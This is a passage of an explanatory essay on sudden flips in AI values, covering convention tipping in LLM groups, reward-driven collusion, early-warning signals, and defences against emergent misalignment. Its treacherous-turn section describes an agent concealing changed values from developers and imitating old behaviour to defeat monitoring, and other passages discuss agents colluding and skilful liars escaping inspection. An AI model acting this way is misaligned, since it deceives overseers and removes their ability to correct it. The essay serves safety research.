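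In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, the majority adopted it. With 25% to 27% confederates, 72% to 100% of the others did. In one pair of groups, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A simplified version of the rule Centola and colleagues used to model their participants shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose all ordinary members remember the names their last twelve partners used and choose the more common one. If 20% of the group always use the new name, some ordinary members will by chance meet enough of them to switch. They soon switch back, so only about 2% of ordinary members are using the new name at any moment. With a minority of 24%, about 7% are. Above roughly 24.2%, those who have switched persuade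 others faster than they switch back, and nearly everyone ends up using the new name.

This is the same kind of flip as the auditor's, with the share of committed members as the control parameter. It also has hysteresis. Once everyone remembers only the new name, the minority can leave and the name will stay. Restoring the old name would take another committed minority of about the same size. The calculation agrees well with the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues obtained from their model for large populations. Their experiment tested the threshold in only one direction, since they report no group in which the confederates later left.

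Centola and colleagues emphasise that 25% isn't a universal figure. In their model, the threshold is lower when people have short memories. A name for a face is also very unlike a value, because nobody minds which name the group adopts. They expect attachment to the old convention to raise the threshold, though in their model it does so only slightly.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a similar game played by groups of language models that are now several generations old. Each model had to choose the same letter as its partner, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. It saw only its last few rounds, usually five. All the groups reached agreement.

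Groups often preferred one letter even though single models did not, so testing a single model would not have revealed the preference. When the choice was between Q and M, models without any history picked each about half the time, but all 40 groups of Llama-3.1-70B settled on M. The preference appeared only after a few rounds. After failing with M and then Q, the model returned to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q only 45% of the time.

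Ashery and colleagues then started groups in complete agreement and added models that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of added models that flipped the group.

| Model | Group size | Needed to flip a group from M to Q | Needed to flip a group from Q to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
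| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means agreement on Q wasn't an attractor for Llama-3.1-70B, because the group left it without any dissenters pushing it. In the other cases, the threshold depended on the model and often on the direction. Each figure comes from ten runs, except those for Llama-3-70B, which come from only three. That model's memory also covered only three rounds, which may partly explain why so few dissenters could flip it.

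For people who rely on groups of AI agents, the variation between models matters more than any one figure. A group that has agreed on a harmless convention may keep it even when almost half its members push for another, or may abandon it because of a single member. Neither the group's agreement nor tests of single agents would show which is the case. Whether this also applies to conventions that conflict with a model's training is unknown, because the conventions tested were letters, which don't conflict with it.

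### Rewards for joining in

The experiments described so far gave agents no reason to break a rule they had learned. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that agents that learn from their own results can tip from following their training to doing whatever is rewarded. The agents' parameters stayed fixed in this study, and "self-evolution" meant that a record of past actions and rewards grew in the prompt.

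In the clearest experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B each chose whether to collude. The colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough copies colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Copies that stayed out kept what they had. Han and colleagues had trained some versions of the model against collusion. When success required four colluders, the original model colluded 77% of the time in the first round, compared with 57% for a version trained with DPO and 36% for one trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, collusion rose when success required two or four colluders and fell, often almost to zero, when it required six or eight.

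A threshold would explain this. An agent that only wanted to maximise its expected capital would collude if it thought success more likely than not. If the other seven agents each collude with the same probability, the agent would join them only if that probability exceeded about 9% when success takes two colluders, 36% when it takes four, 64% when it takes six and 91% when it takes eight. Groups above the threshold should move towards full collusion and groups below it towards none. In one run with the GRPO version, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. As with the two villages, the average rates that Han and colleagues report could combine groups that moved in opposite directions.

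Their experiment with single agents shows what looks like a habit forming gradually, rather than a sudden flip. Agents could solve mathematics problems with a programming tool, at a higher cost, or without it. After easy problems that didn't need the tool, they used it less on hard ones that did. For the version of Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, tool use fell from 57% with no easy problems first to 41%, 33%, 27%, 22% and 17% after one to five of them. The biggest drop came first and the later ones were mostly smaller. Using a tool less to save money is also not much of a change in values.

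In a third experiment, eight agents bargained over a number that some had to push up and others down. An agent broke its role if its proposal didn't move the number in its assigned direction. Agents in a very small minority broke their roles more often, and violations became more common over six rounds for the original Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini. But violations stayed rare in a version of Qwen trained with DPO to keep to its role. This weakens Han and colleagues' general claim that alignment training offers little protection, since here the protection lasted throughout the experiment.

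### Does competition select for selfish AI?

None of these experiments involved selection, because successful agents never left more copies than unsuccessful ones. But Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that selection will shape AI systems. Natural selection requires only that things vary, that new ones resemble old ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly. Competing companies and armed forces will tend to keep the systems that benefit them most, including systems that deceive or seek power. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish in the biological sense, meaning that they help their bearer spread at the expense of others, whatever the bearer wants.

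Developers, not nature, select which AI models are kept, so they can discard a model that lies, much as farmers have bred aggression out of cattle for thousands of years. Developers can also inspect and retrain a model, which a farmer can't do with a bull. But competition can weaken this control. If customers prefer the products of a less careful company, its models will spread and the careful company's will not, even though people made every decision.

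Both sides describe real pressures, and the outcome depends on which is stronger. Suppose one in a hundred automated sales agents misleads customers, and its higher sales lead firms to copy it 10% more often each quarter than an honest one. Misleading agents would make up half of all agents after about twelve years. But the misleading agents would die out if inspectors removed more than 9.1% of them each quarter. Slightly less careful inspection could therefore reverse the long-run result, although the change would be slow and better inspection would undo it.

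Inspection is also a form of selection, but it acts only on what inspectors can see. If they catch 20% of the clumsy liars each quarter but only 5% of the skilful ones, the clumsy liars disappear and the skilful ones continue to spread. Farmers rarely had this problem when breeding for temperament, because a bull doesn't hide its temper. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for traits that are profitable and hard to detect. It is much weaker for open aggression or disobedience, because most customers would refuse to buy agents that behaved that way.

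## Can a sudden flip be seen coming?

Some sudden flips can be seen coming, because a system that is about to lose its attractor recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Biologists have detected this slowing in laboratory populations near collapse. But it doesn't precede flips caused by chance or rapid change, and nobody seems to have shown that it precedes flips in the values of a person or a language model. Researchers have found other early signals in the training of neural networks, mostly in runs whose outcome they already knew.

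### Why recovery slows before a flip

Suppose a flattering client leaves the auditor slightly more lenient than usual, at a small distance y from her attractor. So close to the attractor, the pull back is proportional to the distance:

dy/dt = −k·y, so y(t) = y(0)·e^(−kt)

The recovery rate k is 3x² − r, which comes from the slope at the attractor of the equation for slow shifts and sudden flips. With r = 1 and no pressure, she rests at x = −1 and k is 2. As the pressure rises, the attractor moves towards the ridge and k falls, which is called critical slowing down. When the attractor and the ridge meet, k reaches zero.

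An observer usually can't push the auditor and time her recovery, but ordinary life constantly pushes her in small random ways. If this noise has strength s, it adds s² to the variance of her position (the average squared distance from the attractor) in each unit of time. Recovery removes variance at a rate of 2k times its current value. These effects balance when the variance is s²/(2k), so slower recovery (smaller k) means larger fluctuations. Slower recovery also makes successive readings more alike, because the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is e^(−k), the fraction of a disturbance that remains after that time.

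| Pressure h | Recovery rate k | Variance, relative to h = 0 | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 3.8 | 0.59 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Fluctuations in her position can warn of a flip that the average doesn't reveal. When the pressure reaches 0.3, the variance has already more than doubled, but her average position has moved only from −1 to −0.79. She flips at a pressure of 0.385, whereas extending the trend in her average position in a straight line would predict that she becomes lenient at about 1.4.

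*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which such signals appeared before a sudden change. Yeast populations fluctuated more, and their successive readings became more alike, near the density below which they collapse. Cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they approached a collapse caused by too much light. Researchers also introduced a predator into a lake to push it towards a sudden change, and saw warning signals beforehand, using a neighbouring lake for comparison. In each case the researchers had good reason to expect the kind of bifurcation in which an attractor meets a ridge, but no one yet has comparable reason to expect one in a language model.

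### Flips without a warning

The auditor can also flip by chance while the pressure stays constant. At a pressure of 0.2 with noise of strength 0.2, she flips after roughly 350 units of time on average. Her recovery rate stays at 1.32 throughout, so neither the variance nor the correlation rises as the flip approaches. According to *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), flips due purely to chance may never be detectable in advance. A good estimate of k could still be useful. Slower recovery usually goes with a lower barrier, so a low k would indicate that she is at greater risk, though not when she will flip.

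A flip caused by rapid change can be just as hard to anticipate. Suppose the auditing rules have been stable for years and suddenly start tightening at 0.5 per unit of time. She crosses the ridge about five units later, and nothing in her earlier behaviour could have revealed that she would. If the tightening sped up gradually, her recovery would slow down before she crossed, but an observer would notice only by measuring her position relative to the moving rules.

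Even when an attractor weakens gradually, an observer may miss it by measuring the wrong variable. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that the most common warning signals can be absent before a collapse in fairly simple ecological models. In a model with juveniles, adults and predators, the signals appeared only when random disturbances affected the juveniles alone, and then only in the number of juveniles. When the same disturbances affected all three groups, the signals disappeared. This happens because recovery slows in one direction, while disturbances in other directions fade as quickly as before. Similarly, repeated questions about a model's politics might show nothing unusual while its honesty was close to a threshold.

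In *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, Kato and Masuda (2026) tested how well warning indicators work when only part of a system is observed. They simulated networks of oscillators, units that each repeat a cycle and can fall into step with one another. Some indicators did nearly as well with four or five well-chosen oscillators, out of 100 to 217, as with all of them. But the best way of choosing those few required observing the whole network when it was already close to the transition. An observer who doesn't know where the transition lies may choose less well.

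Some systems even fluctuate less before they collapse. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which prey numbers vary chaotically, but vary less as predation approaches the level that wipes the prey out. They also describe models of dry landscapes in which one patch of vegetation flips and converts its neighbours. The change can spread across the landscape while each patch is still far from its own threshold. A change in values might spread in the same way through a group of AI agents that copy one another.

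### Warnings without a flip

Critical slowing down shows that an attractor is weakening, but not what will replace it. If the pressure in the auditor's equation stays at zero and r rises from −1 to −0.1, the recovery rate drops from 1 to 0.1 and the variance grows tenfold. Yet when r passes zero, she only moves gradually to one side, so an alarm based on variance would have gone off before a harmless change.

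The usual warning signals can rise even when no sudden flip is coming. Boettiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers cut the food supply of water fleas until the population could no longer sustain itself. The signals rose beforehand, but in this kind of bifurcation the population's resting level falls smoothly to zero. The signals can also rise in systems with no bifurcation at all. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show them without any critical transition.

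Variance is an especially ambiguous signal because it also rises when the disturbances get stronger. If the auditor takes on more varied clients and the disturbances double in strength, the variance of her readings quadruples even though she recovers as quickly as before. The correlation between readings stays the same in that case, so it makes sense to check both. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that variability rose before every known crash in its market data, but without critical slowing down. Seven other strong rises in variability led to no crash.

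### Short records and selected cases

The method needs many readings. With 20, an estimate of the correlation is typically off by about 0.2, so a rise from 0.14 to 0.42 could easily be luck. With 200, the typical error is about 0.07 and the same rise is fairly clear. The Dutch value survey had only seven measurements per person. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, concludes that such signals are most useful for suggesting hypotheses. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports that the signals are of limited use even in lakes, one of the settings where the method is most often applied.

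Variance is easier to estimate for artificial agents because experimenters can copy them instead of collecting a long record. A hundred copies under the same pressure typically give an estimate within about 14% of the true variance, which is precise enough to detect a doubling.

Copies also help to avoid a mistake that *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) found in research on past collapses. The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from trials such as one that the California Supreme Court reviewed in 1968. An expert had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. The chance that an innocent person would match differs from the chance that a person who matches is innocent, because several people among millions may match.

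Boettiger and Hastings looked for the equivalent error in research on warning signals by simulating a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held all conditions constant, so no attractor was weakening and there was nothing to warn of. The population still died out by chance in 266 runs. When they examined only the records leading up to these collapses, variance and correlation tended to rise more than in the runs as a whole.

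The rise occurred because a population that reaches the threshold by chance has to get there through a run of bad luck, and readings that all move in the same direction look both more variable and more correlated. Someone who collected famous collapses from history would find this pattern and could mistake it for critical slowing down. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching bifurcation to the same 266 records gave no false alarms, although Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that the model-based method is immune to them. They recommend experiments with many replicates, including those that never collapse.

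The same error could easily occur in AI safety. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 fine-tuning jobs, and the model flips in ten of them. A signal rises before eight of those flips, but also in about 150 (15%) of the other runs. An analyst who studied only the ten flips would give the signal an 80% success rate, even though only about one alarm in twenty was followed by a flip.

### Does one kind of collapse give no warning at all?

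Truong and Truong (2025) go much further in *Entropy Collapse*, arguing that when feedback favours whatever is already common, a system can lose its variety suddenly, without any critical slowing down. They apply this argument to language models that train repeatedly on their own output.

Their main model has N options, each with a probability. Each round, it raises the probabilities to the power α, which favours the more common options, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then replaces a share β of the result with an even mixture of all the options. For a language model, α is high when the model favours its most likely words, and β is the share of fresh data from outside. An even spread is stable while α is below 1/(1 − β), but one option takes over when α is above that threshold. With 10% fresh data, the threshold is 1.11.

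In Truong and Truong's model, small disturbances fade more slowly as the threshold nears, a pattern called critical slowing down. Their own calculation shows that each round multiplies a small departure from the even spread by (1 − β)·α, which reaches 1 at the threshold. With 10% fresh data, the share of a small disturbance that remains after ten rounds is 0.03% when α is 0.5, 35% when α is 1, and 90% when α is 1.1. This counts against their claim that the variance and the correlation over time stay finite right up to the threshold, and against their conclusion that monitoring can't give advance notice.

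The mistake seems to come from assuming that recovery slows only before continuous transitions. The auditor's flip is a discontinuous jump with hysteresis, yet her recovery slows as it approaches. Truong and Truong accept that the signals work for this kind of bifurcation, but they classify it as continuous. They also say that the even spread is the only attractor below the threshold, but they observed two stable states just below it in a small neural network.

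Some collapses may still come without noticeable warning. Where both states exist, a chance disturbance can cause a collapse before the slowing becomes noticeable, and a developer who changes α in one large step may skip the range where the slowing would show. The exact results hold only for one family of rules, and they require fresh data that contains every option equally often, which real text never does. The test network had a vocabulary of only 50 words or symbols, and it collapsed at a threshold about 15% higher than predicted. The results also concern only the variety of a model's output, which a model can lose without any change in its values.

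### What studies of depression found

Psychologists have looked for critical slowing down in moods, which people can report many times a day. In 2014, van de Leemput and colleagues analysed such reports from healthy people and from patients with depression. Those who were closer to a shift into or out of depression tended to have emotions that varied more, carried over more from one report to the next, and were more closely correlated with one another. But this finding compares different people, whereas the theory predicts that recovery will slow within one person as the change approaches. Someone whose moods always fade slowly may be more prone to depression for other reasons.

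Wichers, Groot and colleagues tested that prediction in 2016. They followed a man with a history of depression who recorded his feelings several times a day for about eight months, as his antidepressant dose was gradually reduced. The signals rose before his symptoms returned. This was the right kind of measurement, but one man who relapsed can't show how often the same rise occurs in people who stay well. The change in medication could also have affected his mood fluctuations directly. Later reviews, including one by Helmich and colleagues in 2021, are more cautious about using the method to predict changes in individual patients.

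The studies tracked moods, and values would be far harder to track. Moods often recover within hours, so a few weeks of reports can cover many recoveries. If a value took three months to recover from a disturbance, 200 readings at three-month intervals would take fifty years. The research on depression supports the idea that a person's recovery from disturbances can slow before a psychological change, but it did not test this for values.

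### Early signals in neural networks

The theory of critical slowing down assumes that a system stays near its attractor while conditions change slowly. Fine-tuning usually doesn't fit this assumption, because the model gets the full dose of new data from the first step and moves towards a new resting point throughout. One measure may change before another, but this needn't mean that an attractor is about to disappear.

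Park, Chauhan and Liu looked for such an order in *Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical and mathematical examples. Every two training steps, another model scored Qwen's answers from 0 to 100 for malice and hallucination (making up facts). The scoring method came from work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

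In the medical runs with misaligned data, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, malice had reached 31 on the mildly misaligned data and 47 on the strongly misaligned data. Park and colleagues report that hallucination leads malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, and compare it to a canary in a coal mine. That lead is hard to reconcile with the starting points they give, which are only 12 to 14 steps apart.

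In the mathematical runs, hallucination also rose above 60 but malice stayed close to zero, so using hallucination as a warning sign would have produced a false alarm. Hallucination may also come first because the misaligned medical answers contained false claims, which the model learned to imitate before its behaviour changed more broadly. Similarly, the fine-tuned coding models began to write insecure code before they gave harmful advice. Park and colleagues found the order afterwards, in one model, and didn't test whether stopping at the first signal would have prevented the malice. Their measure of malice does come closer to measuring values than anything else in this research. But the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as gradual, so even a reliable warning sign wouldn't show that a sudden flip can be anticipated.

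*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) starts from a theory of bifurcations instead. Yang attaches a small probe to a network to sort its internal states into groups without labels. At first, all the groups have the same centre. The measure is the ratio β/β_c, where β is how sharply the probe distinguishes the groups and β_c is one divided by the variance of the internal states in the direction where they vary most. When the ratio passes 1, the shared centre becomes unstable and the groups begin to separate. This bifurcation occurs in the attached probe and is the same "safe" kind that the auditor undergoes when r passes zero without any pressure.

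Yang then altered the training of networks that learn to represent images. Leaving out a safeguard against collapse changed the ratio noticeably by the second pass through the data, eight passes before accuracy changed. Accuracy ended at about 25%, compared with 55% in normal training. Training on smaller batches of images changed the ratio just as early, but accuracy ended at about 70%. So the measure can detect that training has changed, but not whether the result will be better or worse.

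In a test on a partly trained network, using smaller batches had noticeably changed the ratio after 25 batches, when the loss had barely changed (6.87 compared with 6.81). Yang ran each of these conditions only once and, as he acknowledges, chose the thresholds for a noticeable change afterwards. He also knew which runs he had altered. A fairer test would fix the threshold first and apply it to many runs without the tester knowing which had been altered.

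Yang goes further, arguing that the ratio and the amount of weight decay together predict grokking, the delayed success on new examples that some small networks show. In all 15 runs of his main experiment, the ratio passed 1 within the first 34 to 60 steps. Grokking followed after about 8,900 steps at the highest weight decay setting, and after about 147,000 in a further series with a tenth as much weight decay. The three runs without weight decay did not grok within 50,000 steps. But the ratio passed 1 at about the same time with and without weight decay, so that crossing didn't distinguish networks that would grok from those that wouldn't.

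Yang's best early prediction concerns sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations down into many separate features. After 5% of training, Yang ranked the features by how consistently each responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. The top tenth later reached an average consistency of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance, and the result held in three runs. This shows that some later structure is visible early, but the structure measured here concerns parts of speech rather than values.

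*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that watching the loss isn't enough. It tracks how a model ranks the correct word among close alternatives. In five kinds of model, the correct word rose from far down the list to first place over several passes through the data, with no visible kink in the loss. The ranking shows the change as it happens but gives no advance warning. Like a pass-or-fail score, a rank can also jump when the underlying change is smooth.

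A model's internal states don't always change before its behaviour does. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that early in fine-tuning, behaviour changes quickly while the internal representations stay the same. A monitor that tracked only the representations could therefore react too late.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested whether probes that read a model's activations could warn before the model got stuck repeating itself. For the models Apertus and Llama, the alarm came before most of the loops. The Mistral probes detected 99% of the failures, which would look excellent in an evaluation that only counted detections, but they usually did so only after the loop had begun.

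Developers could also train a warning system on examples of past flips, but it might not work on a new kind of model. Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, trained neural networks to recognise approaching transitions in three simulated systems. The networks were very accurate on the systems they were trained on. On an unfamiliar system, they sometimes did almost as well and sometimes no better than chance. Even when a network trained on one system worked well on another, a network trained on the second could do poorly on the first.

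No one seems to have published a test of critical slowing down in a model's values during fine-tuning. An experimenter could run one by training models on mixtures with increasing shares of bad examples until their values settle. Each model would then get a short burst of extra bad examples, and the experimenter would time how long its values take to return to where they had settled. If a flip is approaching, the return should take longer at each successive mixture. The experimenter would have to use the early mixtures to predict the share of bad examples at which the flip happens, before training on the later ones.

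### Would a sharp left turn give warning?

The same question arises on a larger scale in the debate over the sharp left turn, a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour fails to keep up. In a 2022 post, *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued that researchers might get a warning. They pointed to tests on which accuracy jumped suddenly as language models got larger, although the log-likelihood of the correct answer had been rising smoothly long before the jump.

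Perez and Nanda proposed tracking dangerous behaviour in the same way. Suppose the log-odds of a deceptive answer are −14, −12 and −10 in three successive models. The probability in the third model is only one in 22,000, but if the trend continues, it will reach 50% five models later. They expected the trend to show whether a behaviour was likely to emerge, but not exactly when.

Tracking the log-odds is a good way to catch steep but smooth changes, and it is easy to try. It depends on knowing which behaviour to measure, and a low but rising probability of deceptive words isn't quite the same as a growing tendency to deceive. It also works less well for a true flip, because the average hardly moves beforehand. Measuring recovery would catch different kinds of change, so monitors would do well to use both.

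The LessWrong discussion *it matters when the first sharp left turn happens* considers how early such a turn might come. Researchers can study it safely and learn what precedes it if it happens first in weak models, but they may not get that chance if it happens only near human-level ability. One participant replied that even human-level systems could be studied inside simulations, while another doubted that anyone could contain them. Putting weak models in situations that encourage failure might help if weak and strong models fail in similar ways.

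People who expect a sharp left turn often point to human evolution, since human abilities grew enormously in a period too short for much biological change. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this comparison is misleading. Evolution relied heavily on what each individual learned during its life, but most of that learning was lost when the individual died. Once people could pass on substantial knowledge through culture, progress seemed to leap ahead. Pope attributes the leap to this unusual shift from losing knowledge to keeping it, and sees no reason there to expect the same in AI. Some defenders of the idea answer that the relevant change, to systems that keep learning by themselves without limit, hasn't begun yet. If so, smooth progress up to now is weak evidence that the change will be smooth, and we can't learn the warning signs from it.

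A sudden flip is hardest to foresee when the agent hides its change. Suppose an agent's values have shifted and it understands that its developers would retrain it if they knew. It keeps behaving as before until it thinks they can no longer stop it, then acts on its new values all at once. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. The agent's behaviour changes abruptly, although its values may have changed slowly months earlier. Looking for critical slowing down would give no warning of that moment, because the agent chooses when to act and the change in behaviour doesn't require an attractor to disappear. If the agent imitated its old behaviour carefully, the small involuntary fluctuations that the method relies on could even vanish from its answers.

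Developers would then have to rely on evidence that the agent controls less well. They could monitor its activations, such as its position on the Assistant Axis, or test it in situations that it doesn't recognise as tests. Their best opportunity probably comes early, because an agent has no reason to hide a change until it has changed, and even then it may not be able to hide it convincingly. Frequent measurements from the start of training could catch a slow shift before the agent can hide it, but they are much less likely to catch a flip that starts and finishes between two tests.

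## Can a flip be prevented, or reversed afterwards?

Developers can prevent most of the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on bad examples causes, and they can undo most of it afterwards with little training. But after either remedy, the bad behaviour often survives in situations that resemble the bad examples. The surest remedy is to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, although people can't do this with their own character.

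The equation for slow shifts and sudden flips suggests that a developer can intervene by lowering the pressure, holding the agent closer to its original attractor, reducing random disturbances, changing conditions more slowly, or putting the agent back where it was. Most experiments on these measures concern emergent misalignment, which has looked like a smooth change so far, so they test defences against value drift in general rather than against flips specifically.

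### Lowering the pressure

The most direct way to make a flip less likely is to remove bad examples from the training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a threshold of 75% bad examples for insecure code, but only 25% for subtly wrong health advice. Developers therefore can't rely on a single safe percentage.

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in and changes what the model learns from them. Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* tested the method, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. In each training example, the developer adds an instruction to show the bad trait. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital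 letters. When every example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

The instruction used against emergent misalignment was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Models trained with it still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects. Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes a model less when the model already assigns the examples a higher probability. An instruction to be evil already makes a bad answer likely, so the model has less to learn, which corresponds to a lower h in the equation. A very similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection, which supports this explanation.

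Wichers and colleagues trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated on their tests. With the better instructions, it wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it learned to program without learning to cheat. They also found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad trait before training, the better it usually protects against it, which helps developers choose one. But developers have to know the trait in advance, and the protection seemed to weaken with longer training. Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

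Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious drawback. Models inoculated with the evil-assistant instruction became misaligned again under innocent instructions, such as one to seek the truth. In another experiment, 90 examples among 3,000 harmless ones taught GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Hitler when questions were in a certain format. It then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing nearly eliminated this when the model was later used without the instruction, but with it the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. Inoculation seems to have tied the persona to cues that nobody could have fully predicted.

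The problem is smaller when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, this reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Dubiński and colleagues think this may partly explain why inoculation worked better in reinforcement learning experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, where it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

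Persona vectors allow a similar method inside the model. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced them in 2025, have a model answer the same questions under two instructions, for example to be evil and to be helpful. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other to get the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process needs only a description of the trait in words. Developers can then monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations point in the vector's direction, or suppress it by subtracting the vector while the model answers. In preventive steering, they add the evil vector during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait in the bad examples, training doesn't have to change the parameters to produce it.

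### Pulling the model back towards its starting point

Developers can also penalise the model for changing. In the most common version, training minimises

loss on the new examples + λ·(KL divergence from the original model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For small changes this works like a spring, because the pull back grows in proportion to the distance.

The auditor's equation shows what a spring does to a flip. If something pulls her back towards her original position of −1 with strength λ, the equation becomes

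dx/dt = (h − λ) + (r − λ)·x − x³

The spring effectively lowers both the pressure and r. With r = 1 and a spring strength of λ = 0.4, she flips when h reaches 0.58 instead of 0.385, and flips back once h falls below 0.22 instead of −0.385. So even with a moderate spring, she flips back when the pressure ends, and if λ is 1 or more, she can't flip at all. This result is about the equation, and nobody has shown that a penalty does the same to a language model's values.

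A penalty that keeps a model close to its original state works only while it is applied. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little further training without the penalty is enough for broad misalignment to appear.

Mixing good examples into the fine-tuning data also counteracts a flip, because a model that gives bad advice on every subject predicts those examples poorly. To find the most useful ones, Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate by how much worse misaligned models predicted it than an aligned model did. They kept the highest-scoring examples and left out refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice, using each defence in turn. The good examples added 5% to the data.

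The first two columns of results are averages over the four subjects. The last column comes from a separate, harmless algebra task in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing had swapped meanings.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers | Correct answers in the new algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 30% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
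| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8% | 17.8% | 29% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 35% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 35% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 29% |
| Chosen good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36% |

The KL penalty prevented misalignment but also kept the model from learning the algebra, since the correct answers were very improbable under the original model. It did no harm on questions in Faroese, so the algebra may be an extreme case. Preventive steering worked best against misalignment but badly disrupted reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on mathematics problems without steering, but fell to 38% with steering at the same strength. The evil vector probably spoils the attempts the model is supposed to learn from. Mixing in good examples caused no such loss. Inoculation prompting did better in a larger model than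 in this one. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

However, good results on general questions can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even with 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked for the answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. They found the same effect after training a model on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

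These results suggest that the 75% threshold for insecure code may be where misalignment spreads beyond coding, and that it starts well below that level, although the two studies used different good examples. Wang and colleagues also found that an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the data were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. They suggest using this feature as an early warning. But Dubiński and colleagues report that 5% insecure code already caused some misaligned answers to coding-style prompts, so the feature may have picked up misalignment that the ordinary test missed.

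Penalties aimed at a single internal direction have a different weakness, which is that training can get round them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which this happened to a mild penalty on misaligned features by the second pass through the data. In the paper's own experiment, which removed the relevant directions completely, the misalignment had not returned by the second pass. This is encouraging, although two passes is a short trial.

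### A floor under the persona

Even a well-trained model can move away from its usual persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues, who measured this movement along the Assistant Axis, limit it with activation capping. At each step in writing an answer, they replace the activations a of a layer with

a − v·min(a·v − τ, 0)

Here v is a vector of length 1 along the axis, a·v is the model's position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, capping raises a position of 7 to 10 but leaves a position of 12 unchanged, so it limits movement in only one direction.

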